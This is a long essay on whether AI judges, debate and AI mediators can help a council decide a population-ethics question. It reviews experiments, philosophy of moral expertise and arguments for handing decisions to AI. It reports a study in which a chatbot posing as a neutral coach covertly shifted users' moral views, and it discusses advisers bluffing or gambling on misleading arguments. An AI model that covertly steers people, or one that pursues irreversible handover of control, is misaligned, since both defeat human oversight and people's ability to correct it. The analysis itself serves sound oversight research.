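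The judges' written reasons help separate error from discretion. Seventeen South Dakota judges chose Nebraska law when both friends had lived in Kansas. Nine said the friends lived in different states, overlooking that only their homes at the time of the accident count. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. This is an error because it rests on a misunderstanding that the judge would presumably want corrected. In Wyoming, by contrast, two judges avoided the cap by openly invoking an exception for public policy. They may have been wrong to do so, but they hadn't overlooked the rule.

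Some decisions contain both error and discretion. One South Dakota judge listed the connections to Kansas, including the accident, the medical treatment and the car rental, and found that they outweighed the friends' shared home in Nebraska. The standard arguably permits that. But the judge also believed that the driver had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, which the case file contradicts. A reasonable way to tell which mattered is to correct the mistake and ask the judge again. If the decision changes, the original was an error, but if it stays the same and the standard allows it, the judge was exercising discretion.

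A score for following the law doesn't capture this distinction, and it can hide a consistent bias. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, about the same as the human judges, but it always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule. It apparently applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's instructions.

If the council adopts a firm rule, such as a minimum standard of living that no plan may breach, a judge like GPT-5 should apply it more reliably than people would. But the judge may also apply the rule in a case its authors didn't foresee, where the members would have wanted an exception. "Choose the better plan" is even more open to interpretation than South Dakota's standard, so two judges could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

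### Scoring judges against experts

Where there are no facts or rules to score against, researchers can use experts' opinions. TASTE, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in August 2026, asks models which of two AI safety research proposals is better and compares their answers with researchers' scores. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the scores 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed with each other 83% of the time.

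People therefore did clearly better than the best model, whereas in Posner and Saran's legal case the newest models followed the law far more often than human judges did. A model that applies explicit rules well may not be good at this kind of judgment.

A model may score low on TASTE because it judges research badly, or because the experts share preferences that have little to do with which research will succeed. Carrying out the proposals could eventually show which explanation is right. A similar test for the council's judge might measure how closely it agrees with a panel of moral philosophers. But no later result would show whether the philosophers were right about A and B, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments showed that philosophers' own answers shift with the order in which they read the cases.

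### From factual claims to moral questions

Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their experiment because a change of mind after a debate would not have shown that anyone's judgment had improved. They plan a separate study using other measures, such as bias and fairness.

Some of the results on factual questions should still apply to the council, because parts of its debate are factual, including how much food the territory can produce and how hard it would be to switch plans later. AI judges may be better than the members at judging these parts, though by less than on questions about supersonic aircraft, because no model's training data will include the facts about an unsettled territory. The advisers' evidence would then matter more, as it did in the experiments with hidden texts.

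The danger of relying on a lone adviser probably carries over to moral questions too. People in consultancies became much more confident without becoming more accurate, and there is no obvious reason a moral question would prevent that. The members might feel surer of plan A after an hour with its adviser for reasons unrelated to the plan's merits. Slanted rhetoric swayed readers of detective stories in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and it could sway the members too.

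The AI judges' large lead does not carry over to population ethics. They led mostly because they had already learned the answers, whereas the material a model has learned from on population ethics is divided. A model may have learned the more popular side more thoroughly, but that would not show that the popular side is right. For the same reason, a verdict would gain little support from agreement among several models, or from the kind of consistency that an AI judge showed on moral questions in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment.

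Confidence is also harder to use on moral questions. In the 2026 experiment, people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, so it made sense to give their votes more weight. Confidence on a factual question partly reflects knowledge, but on a moral question it may reflect conviction, upbringing or never having met a serious opponent. If the council weighted its votes by confidence, its most dogmatic members would gain influence, and nobody could check whether their judgments deserved the extra weight.

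The council would most like to rely on the finding that debate helped human judges, but that finding only partly transfers to its own case. Debate changed the minds of 23 of its 92 human judges, while consultancy changed the minds of 34 out of 80. Without the answer key, consultancy would have looked more effective, since it changed more minds and left people more confident. The key showed that most of the changes after debate were corrections, while consultancy moved roughly as many people to the wrong answer as to the right one. The council would have no key to show which of its members had been right. It could still count how many moved from A to B and how many moved the other way, ask which arguments had moved them, and correct any factual mistakes in their reasons to see whether they moved back.

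## If an AI judged moral questions better, should people accept its verdict?

Doubts about AI judges would matter less if one of them decided moral questions better than the council. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let such systems decide. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He is discussing most of civilisation's high-stakes decisions and AI systems far more capable than today's, but the argument also applies to a council choosing between plans A and B.

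### The case for letting the AI decide

Human societies have a poor moral record. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Evan Williams, who challenges readers to name one society besides their own that did not oppress people over some irrelevant trait, fight unnecessary wars or routinely torture prisoners. If nearly every other society went badly wrong, it would be surprising if ours had not. Most people neglect wild animals' suffering without ever having considered whether it matters, which may be one such error. A future error might be neglecting digital minds (conscious AI systems), which could far outnumber people.

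Population ethics shows how bad a wrong moral answer could be. Totalists judge a population by its total wellbeing. Critical-level theorists think an extra happy life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. The critical-level theorist's ideal world might have only about 1% of the possible value by totalist standards. The totalist's ideal world might be bad overall by critical-level standards, if most of its people fell below that level. The council faces the same kind of choice on a smaller scale.

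Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to choose better than people because developers can aim to make them compassionate and scrupulous, whereas evolution had no such aim. He also expects them to become much more intelligent than people eventually. They could also keep up with rapid technological change, though speed matters less for a council that can deliberate until construction starts.

A more cautious council might hear the AI's advice but make the final decision itself. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people would ignore the advice when it mattered most. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. People have also tended to make the moral changes they minded least, so the errors left for an AI to correct will be the ones they least want to give up. This is a good argument against relying on advice alone. But a biased AI would also give advice that people disliked, so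 the council can't treat its reluctance as a sign that the advice is right.

He compares keeping the final say to giving a complete amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose people choose correctly between two options 60% of the time and an AI judge does so 75% of the time, with independent errors. The AI alone is right in 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of cases, and the people alone are right in 0.25 × 0.60 = 15%. People who always overruled the AI when they disagreed would therefore lose two right answers for each one they gained. A veto would help only if they used it mainly in the cases where they were right, which might be possible if the AI's mistakes were strange enough for people to spot. Bentham's Bulldog notes that even in chess, a person working with an engine could for a time beat a stronger engine.

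### Why chess is the easier case

An amateur can know that Magnus Carlsen is better at chess without understanding any of his moves, because Carlsen wins and both players accept the rules that define winning. The council has no such record of results for its judge. It may also disagree with the judge about the aim, whereas Carlsen and the amateur disagree only about how to win.

In response to the second problem, Bentham's Bulldog says that if there are moral facts, he thinks people ought to care about those facts even when they conflict with people's present values. If there are none, he thinks the AI should look for a compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of people would become totalists, totalism would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of theories. But the council can't observe what people would believe after such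 reflection, so it would have to trust the AI's prediction.

He would not hand over most critical decisions until AI systems had met six conditions. There should be strong evidence that they have no hidden aims. They should be good at philosophy and sincerely interested in moral truth, willing to revise their values, coherent in their preferences, and far more intelligent than people. They should also have succeeded at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advised people on larger decisions for a time. He accepts that current systems fall short, particularly in coherence.

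These conditions would exclude many bad judges. But success in running a company mostly shows competence at tasks with visible results. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing philosophical ability with specially designed benchmarks and surveys asking professional philosophers whether AI systems have surpassed the best humans. Someone still has to decide what counts as good philosophy, and the judge's authority would depend on that decision.

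### How a novice can choose between experts

Plato asked how someone who knows no medicine could tell a doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) studied a modern version of this problem, in which a novice must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none they trust, and no time to become an expert. The council is in much the same position if an AI judge favours plan A and a respected philosopher favours plan B.

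Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice could use:

- the arguments the two experts give
- how many other experts agree with each
- assessments of the two by other experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can't check many of an expert's premises. But if one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, polished answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide when people pay well for a convincing one. Training on verdicts creates a similar incentive, so the council should expect an AI judge to explain itself fluently whether or not its verdict is sound.

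Counting experts can also mislead, and Goldman uses probability to show why. Let H be the claim that plan A is better, and suppose a first judge, X, accepts H. The council should then change its odds on H according to how much likelier X's verdict is if H is true than if it is false. When a second judge, Y, also accepts H, the council should multiply the new odds by

P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false).

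If Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong, this ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing, even if Y follows X only 40% of the time. If the council starts undecided and X is right 80% of the time, X's verdict has 4 to 1 odds of being right. If Y agrees with X in 90% of the cases where X is right and 60% of those where X is wrong, the ratio is 1.5, and Y's agreement raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Agreement between two judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would raise the probability to 94%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's general principle about opinions that are not independent, but agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

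Credentials depend on the judgment of whoever awards them. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believed in moral expertise but disagreed about what it consists of. Anyone certifying AI judges would have to choose among these views of expertise.

Evidence about interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman describes a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI judge has no stake in the territory, but the company behind it may have interests of its own. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman gives the example of asking ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI. If ChatGPT recommended rules that favoured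 the company, people might reasonably wonder whether to trust it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown expertise even to people who could not have made them. The council could test its judge's predictions about harvests the same way. But the settlers will never be able to check by observation whether the extra lives under plan A were worth the loss in quality.

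### Whether anyone can identify a moral expert

The philosopher Sarah McGrath doubts that anyone can currently identify moral experts. One of her reasons, according to *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014), is that ethics has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". Nor have philosophers come to agree after examining moral questions at length. McGrath allows that some people may be much better than others at answering these questions, but she argues that the rest of us can't tell who they are, and that even the experts can't tell that they are experts.

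Sherman thinks people can sometimes tell who is more likely to be mistaken. McGrath accepted, in response to another critic, that the abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', because money from the slave trade had probably distorted the opponents' moral views. The abolitionists didn't need an independent moral check, since financial interests are known to distort other kinds of judgment. The council can use the same kind of evidence against an AI judge if it finds that the company profits from larger settlements. But ruling out biased judges doesn't show that the remaining ones are better than the council.

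Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, defines experts as people whose testimony others ought to trust. Someone might know far more about morality than most people and still not be a trustworthy adviser. Cholbi argues that moral expertise also requires knowing the correct moral theory, or the best available one. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, a moral expert must accept it. To confirm that its judge is an expert in this sense, the council would have to know which theory of population ethics is correct, and then it would need the judge much less.

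Everyday moral advice is somewhat easier to check than the council's choice. If several people follow a friend's advice about family quarrels and their relationships improve, that is some evidence that the friend has good moral judgment. But the council's choice affects who will exist, and people who never come to exist under plan B can't report that they would have preferred plan A.

### Borrowing a track record from other subjects

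In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes Shulman's proposal for dealing with the missing track record. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases and another on general principles, and they might differ in how much they valued simplicity over a close fit with the data. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers the questions whose answers can't be checked. Several of these systems could contribute to the final answer, so that no single system's peculiarities decided it.

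Such a contest would give the council some useful evidence. A judge that ignores counterexamples in mathematics will probably ignore them in ethics, and one that makes overconfident forecasts may be overconfident about population theory. But a way of reasoning can succeed in one subject for reasons that don't apply in another. For example, the winner might prefer simple theories because simple theories that fit the evidence tend to predict well. Totalism is very simple, since it only requires adding up wellbeing, so the winner may lean towards plan A even though its forecasting record is no evidence that the moral truth is simple.

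Two systems could also do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about the plans, because they started with different intuitions about creating new lives. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions, but hopes that training a superintelligence would remove common human biases, such as the failure to grasp large numbers. He gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He also thinks that if Shulman's method failed, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure an AI had found the right answers.

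In the discussion that Forethought published with the essay, a reader questioned this last claim, arguing that if ethics differs from checkable subjects in known ways, people can try to adjust for the differences by careful reasoning. Another participant suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. This would exclude a judge that approved of slavery, but people have few confident answers in the part of ethics where the council needs help. The first reader replied that people should also ask whether a system's basic standards of reasoning are plausible in themselves. That seems right, but the council would then have to do some of the philosophy it had hoped to leave to the judge.

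### Accepting a moral conclusion on trust

Some philosophers would hesitate to follow a better judge even if the council could identify one. Moral deference means accepting a moral conclusion because a trusted source holds it, without seeing for oneself why it is right. Most people find this stranger than accepting a doctor's diagnosis. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a reliable friend instead of thinking it through herself, and believes the friend's answer that it is wrong.

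Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a set of abilities that people gain mainly through practice. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in her own words, and work out the answer in similar cases. Hearing the answer doesn't give her these abilities. They also matter for acting well. Hills draws on Kant's example of two shopkeepers who give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. She argues that a third shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because somebody told her to, also does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, McGrath likewise argues that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

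Sliwa replies that people defer on moral questions all the time and are often right to. She thinks Eleanor's case seems troubling for other reasons, such as the controversy over eating meat. In one of Sliwa's examples, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the wealthier set of parents to pay more for the wedding. They ask a friend because they know their own interests may affect their judgment. Sliwa compares this to a doctor asking a colleague to read a friend's X-ray. Council members who stand to gain from one of the plans have the same reason as the couple to seek another opinion.

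The philosopher David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that deference is sometimes a duty. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and following a moral expert may be the way to do that. He traces our unease about deference to the connection between moral judgments and emotion. We want people to care directly about a child in danger, and someone who saves the child only because an expert approved seems not to.

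Hills accepts that some people should defer, so the disagreement with her is narrower than it looks. Someone who can't stop after one glass of wine should not copy a temperate person by having one. Similarly, a person with poor moral judgment may do better to follow good advice than to practise on a hard case. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) also grants that deference may be less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad.

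For the council, Enoch has the stronger argument, because other people will suffer from its mistakes. If the council chooses the worse plan, the settlers who have to live under it will gain little from the council's understanding of why it chose that plan. His argument applies only if the council has good reason to think that the AI judges better. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that people are suspicious of moral deference because it looks like deferring to someone no better placed to know than they are. If so, the suspicion is reasonable until an AI has proved that it judges better, and should then fade.

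The council would also know more than Eleanor, since it would have heard the case for each plan and could ask the judge for its reasons. It might understand everything except why the judge gave the number of lives the weight it did. Suppose the judge chooses plan B, and surveyors later discover that the land can feed twice as many people. Only members who understood why B won could tell whether that reason still held, and the others would have to ask the judge again.

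### What people lose when they stop judging

If moral understanding comes from practice, people who leave every hard case to an AI may gradually lose it. Hills and Sliwa did not test this, but both compare moral judgment to practical skills. Sliwa adds that people can learn by deferring, as when a junior doctor asks a more experienced one about difficult X-rays and gets better at reading them. Whether people keep their moral understanding may therefore depend largely on how they use the judge. Council members would get some practice if they reached their own view first and then studied where the judge disagreed, but not if they read only the verdict.

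A loss of skill could also make the AI look better than it is. Suppose people make 40 errors in 100 decisions and the AI makes 25. After twenty years of relying on the AI, suppose people would make 50 on their own. The AI's advantage would have grown from 15 errors to 25 even though its judgment hadn't improved. The case for relying on it would seem stronger, and people would be worse at noticing if it had gone wrong.

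### Decisions that a person owes to others

Some people would object to an AI verdict even if it were certain to be correct. Someone wronged by a friend may want an apology that comes from the friend's own recognition of the wrong, and an AI's finding that an apology is due can't replace that. A defendant may feel entitled to a verdict from fellow citizens who know what prison would mean. The settlers might think they are owed a decision about the shape of their society from people who can answer for that decision.

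Cholbi notes that some philosophers think following another's moral dictates means giving up one's autonomy. He also describes a tension in liberal societies, which rely heavily on experts but expect reasonable people to differ about what makes a life good.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people have an inalienable right to make decisions with enormous effects on others. Voters already delegate most decisions to representatives, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments doctors develop. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results. But voters can question and remove their representatives. Although doctors know more about a treatment's effects, the patient decides whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects. The council's choice between more lives and better lives resembles the patient's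 decision more than the doctor's.

A council can follow an AI's advice and still take responsibility if its members examine the reasons and are prepared to defend the decision to the settlers. This is harder if they have promised in advance to adopt the judge's verdict, whatever it is. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says one advantage of trusted AI advisers is that politicians could cite them to deflect blame for controversial decisions. During a pandemic, that might encourage a cautious official to fund a vaccine early. But if council members deflected blame this way, the settlers could be left with nobody who felt obliged to answer them.

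### Weighing competence against steering

The council can compare the benefit of a better judge with the risk of steering by using invented numbers. Over 100 decisions, suppose again that people would make 40 errors and the AI 25. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the AI is tilted, so that it steers people throughout. If a tilt would cost as much as T additional errors, the expected cost of relying on the AI is

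25 + 0.05T.

This is less than 40 as long as T is below 15 / 0.05 = 300. So the AI is still preferable unless the tilt would do as much harm as 300 errors.

That is a lot, since 100 decisions leave room for only 75 more errors. Even if a tilted AI got every decision wrong, the expected number of errors would be 25 + 0.05 × 75 = 28.75, still well below 40. A tilt can do as much harm as 300 ordinary errors only if its errors are more damaging, for example because they last longer. People's errors vary, so later decision-makers have some chance of noticing and undoing them. But a tilted AI that reviews its own past decisions will tend to leave its errors in place.

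Suppose an ordinary error lasts one generation and counts as 1, while a tilted AI gets all 100 decisions wrong and each error lasts m generations. The two options are equally good when

0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 100m = 40,

which gives m = 3.25. If a handover to the AI were permanent, a tilt could easily last longer than that, and people would do better to keep deciding for themselves.

Now suppose people can go back to deciding for themselves. They discover the tilt after 20 wrong verdicts and decide the remaining 80 questions, making 32 errors. The total is 52, only 12 more than if they had never used the AI. Even with a 50% chance of a tilt, the expected number of errors would be 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 52 = 38.5, slightly fewer than 40. A 50% risk might therefore be acceptable if the handover is reversible, even though a 5% risk could be too high if it is permanent.

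This calculation concerns whether the council can stop using the judge, not whether it can undo the plans. If nobody can undo a plan once construction starts, people's mistakes last as long as the AI's, so permanence alone doesn't favour a human judge. For the council's single choice, the AI has a 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1 = 28.75% chance of being wrong, even if a tilt would guarantee the wrong verdict, compared with 40% for the council. But the AI's advantage disappears if the chance of such a tilt is 20%, and the council has no reliable way to tell 5% from 20%. Over a series of decisions, it could start with a rough guess of that chance and stop using the judge if it began to look tilted, but for one irreversible decision it has to rely on the guess.

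Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handover reversible through some legal process, perhaps like a constitutional convention. But he points out that leaving people in charge is not automatically safer, since people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. On Forethought's podcast, he and the host discussed making a handover binding, so that people could not take back control. That would stop people from overturning correct but unwelcome verdicts, but also from correcting a bias in the AI's judgment, so it makes sense only if they are already almost certain that there is no such bias.

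A legal right to stop following the AI's verdicts would not be enough by itself. People would also have to notice the bias, which could take far more than 20 verdicts when there are no known correct answers to check against, and they would still have to be able to decide well without the AI.

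## What happens if no one gives a verdict?

A council that wants to keep deciding for itself can use the advisers' debate just to bring out considerations. The advisers argue, then each member forms a view and votes. Nobody declares a winner, so the council can't be steered by how a judge weighs those considerations.

But "no verdict" can also mean that the council thinks the question is still open, or that it postpones its decision. Either can happen without the other. The members might think the question is still open and build anyway because the settlers are already on their way, or they might all favour plan B and still wait a year for a soil survey.

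### Arguing that nobody knows

Under the rule in *AI safety via debate*, the judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance on a question that is too hard to answer, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could answer "nobody knows" to everything and win. In the paper's holiday example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that Alaska can't match with an incomparable advantage of its own.

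The paper also gives a more exact example, in which a debate can last only 100 moves and Alice says that a certain board game will take longer than that to decide. She and Bob then play the game, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, Alice was wrong. Otherwise, she has shown that the outcome depends on moves too far ahead for the debate to reach.

One of the council's advisers could do something similar with weights. Suppose the plans score as before, with quality and reversibility weighted equally, so that plan A wins only if the number of lives gets more than about 0.385 of the total weight. If the members think any weight from 0.3 to 0.5 is reasonable for the number of lives, the adviser can show them that A loses at 0.3 and wins at 0.5. The opposing adviser can reply by arguing for a narrower range. If it persuades the members that no weight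 above 0.35 is reasonable, B wins at every remaining weight and the claim of ignorance fails.

A finding of ignorance is still a kind of verdict, because someone has to decide which weights are reasonable. A judge who accepted almost any weight would find nearly every moral question open. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. Developers would notice that failure, but they might miss the opposite one, where a debater ought to admit ignorance and its opponent can't win by pointing that out.

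The paper also suggests a test of whether a debate is working. Further argument should no longer change the judge's mind by the final statement. Researchers can check this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points. Suppose the share of council members who favour plan A after each of six statements is 40%, 65%, 45%, 55%, 50% and 50%. Opinion seems to be settling. If the shares are instead 40%, 65%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 65%, the result depends on who speaks last, and the council would learn little from a vote at that point.

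The council should ask its members privately and follow each one separately, because the average can stay the same while individual members switch sides. Even then, the test can't show whether members are convinced or just tired, and members who ignored both advisers would pass it. Opinions can also settle without agreement. If half the members end up firmly for A and half firmly for B, more statements probably won't help.

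### Advisers that leave the conclusion to the person

Some philosophers have proposed AI advisers that help people reason about a moral question without answering it for them. They are partly reacting to Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's earlier idea of an adviser that works out what a person should do according to their declared principles. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that this assumes people's values are stable, whereas they shift with time and context.

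In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara describes an alternative called SocrAI, which builds on an assistant he designed with Jan Deckers. SocrAI continually questions the user to test whether their moral beliefs fit the facts, use clear concepts, follow logically and are ethically plausible. The user proposes an answer, responds to the questions and has the last word. If a council member said that plan A "does more good", SocrAI might ask whether creating a happy person does that person any good, and where the food estimates came from.

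In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) think this assistant is too neutral, since the real Socrates had a point of view. They propose several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, such as Stoicism or Confucianism, which argue with the user and with one another. The discussion may end in *aporia*, an impasse in which people realise that they don't know the answer. Volkman and Gabriels accept that this makes moral improvement harder. They would judge success by how clearly, cogently and sensitively the user can take part in the conversation, and they say that whether AI mentors would achieve this is an empirical question.

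Theirs is the closest of these proposals to a debate without a verdict. It could also give the council more to think about than two advisers assigned to A and B would. A Confucian mentor might ask what the founders of a settlement owe their descendants, which neither total nor average wellbeing captures. But whoever chose the traditions would influence which questions came up.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, prefers an adviser fitted to one person. It keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the user as they would like to be, and tries to bring the two closer. Suppose it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of their principles, and the user denies holding them. The adviser may have misunderstood the user, the user's values may have changed, or the user may be making an excuse. Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user must each give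 reasons. The adviser asks for better reasons when a change of values is sudden and poorly explained, but it can't overrule the user.

Lang also draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which neither option is better overall and more information wouldn't settle the matter. The person has to commit to one, and an adviser can help them recognise such a choice but can't make it for them. If the choice between A and B is hard in this sense, a judge has no correct verdict to find. However, someone choosing between law and botany mostly commits themselves, while the council commits the settlers. For the same reason, an adviser that kept the members faithful to their own values would not show that those values were good for anyone else. Lang grants that the adviser's conclusions are only as reliable as the values the user aspires to.

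An adviser that mainly asks questions can still steer people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports such changes after people talked to a chatbot that was told to present itself as a neutral ethics coach. People first rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9. The chatbot was told to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, without revealing the direction. To push a rating up, it was to use questions and comparisons to raise matters such as irreversible consequences.

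An adviser could do the same to the council by asking ten questions about overcrowding and only two about the people who will never exist under plan B. A second adviser could ask the missing questions, which is a good reason to prefer several mentors to a single Socrates.

### A machine that drafts common ground

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the Habermas Machine, a system that helps people deliberate without declaring either side the winner. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, who considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

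The members of a group never spoke to one another. Each privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. The members then rated and ranked those drafts themselves. They wrote criticisms of the top one, the system produced revised versions, and the members ranked those. The final ranking selected a statement, which could describe disagreement as well as agreement, without declaring either side of the question the winner.

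In 75 groups, the researchers also made one person the mediator and offered them a generous bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator.

The effect on people's opinions matters more for the council. Agreement, measured as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the procedure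 may matter more than the AI.

Minority views did not disappear. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people. They found some evidence that groups had moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, for example, while opinion on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which people moved, but the estimate did point towards one, and a sample of this size could easily miss a small link.

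Agreement also doesn't show that a group has reached the right answer. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that designing a system to produce consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The council might unanimously agree that the territory should hold "as many people as can live well there". Supporters of A and B could both accept this because it doesn't specify what living well requires. The members would understand one another better, but they would still have to choose a plan.

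### Steering through the question and the summary

Even without a judge, an AI can still make some of the decisions. In the Habermas Machine, the simulated election decides which statements people see. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the machine's creators say that this step did the most to make the statements popular. They warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They suggest, among other things, showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

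Summaries can leave people out too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a study in which 18 language models summarised 3,000 opinions on ten public questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that when models summarised a European Parliament debate in one go, they neglected people who spoke in the middle of it. A more structured method largely fixed this but also revealed differences in how well the summaries represented the parties.

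A biased summary may be harder to resist than a biased verdict. Members who hear that plan A has won know that someone has made a judgment and can reject it, but they may not realise that a summary has left out an objection. The council should therefore let each adviser challenge the summary and ask everyone who spoke to check their own part, although neither safeguard will catch a point that nobody raised.

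The wording of the question can have the same effect. "How many people should the territory hold?" encourages the council to choose a final number, while "What should we build in the first twenty years?" lets it leave the number open. The members should agree on the wording before the advisers begin, and should ask each adviser what the question leaves out.

### Exposing bad arguments when nobody wins

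If nobody can win, an adviser may have no reason to expose its opponent's misleading arguments. Each adviser might give a polished speech without pointing out the other's errors.

This is less of a danger in a single live debate than it seems, because an AI adviser's habits come mostly from its training. A developer could train advisers on verdicts and then let the council use them without a verdict. But the judges used in training could still influence the council through what they rewarded. If the developer left verdicts out of training too, it would need another way to reward an adviser for finding its opponent's mistakes.

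A judge could assess the advisers' conduct and leave the question open. *AI safety via debate* suggests that the judge could penalise misleading behaviour that an opponent exposes, even if the debate fails to answer the original question. If the adviser for plan A misquotes a harvest report, it loses points, but nobody concludes that plan B is better. This works best for factual claims. When the advisers disagree about whether a moving description of a future child is misleading, the judge has to take a moral position again. Advisers might also invent accusations, as critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment often bluffed.

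Dropping the verdict has one advantage for honesty. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. A debater facing a simple win-or-lose verdict has the same incentive. Suppose an honest argument is certain to lose, while a misleading one has a 20% chance of winning and will otherwise end in disgrace. The misleading argument is the better bet. The 2018 paper suggests scoring debaters on a scale from −1 to 1 to discourage such gambles. If honesty earns −0.2, and the misleading argument earns 0.1 when it works and −0.9 when it doesn't, its average is

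0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.7,

so honesty is now the better choice. An adviser that had nothing to win would have no reason to gamble at all.

### When someone has to rule

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker distinguished control over which evidence and arguments come up in a dispute (process control) from control over the outcome (decision control). They argued that when people's interests conflict, the disputants should control the process and a third party should make the decision.

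In a debate without a verdict, the advisers have much of the process control and the council keeps the decision control. This is enough for someone deciding whether to eat meat, because nobody else has to accept the answer. People need a third party's ruling when they must have a single answer but can't agree on one, wait or go separate ways. Two councils that share a river may be in that position if each wants most of the water. A single council can usually settle the matter by voting, but it might need an outside ruling if the vote is tied or if so many members own land in the territory that nobody would trust the result.

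Even when no ruling is necessary, missing a deadline can have the same effect as making a decision. Suppose the builders will begin plan A on 1 March unless the council tells them otherwise. If the members are still listening to arguments on that date, they have in effect chosen A. The adviser for A then only needs to show that the question is still open, not that A is better, and the rule that rewards justified ignorance helps that adviser. Before the debate, the council should agree that if it reaches no conclusion, it will default to the option that is easiest to reverse.

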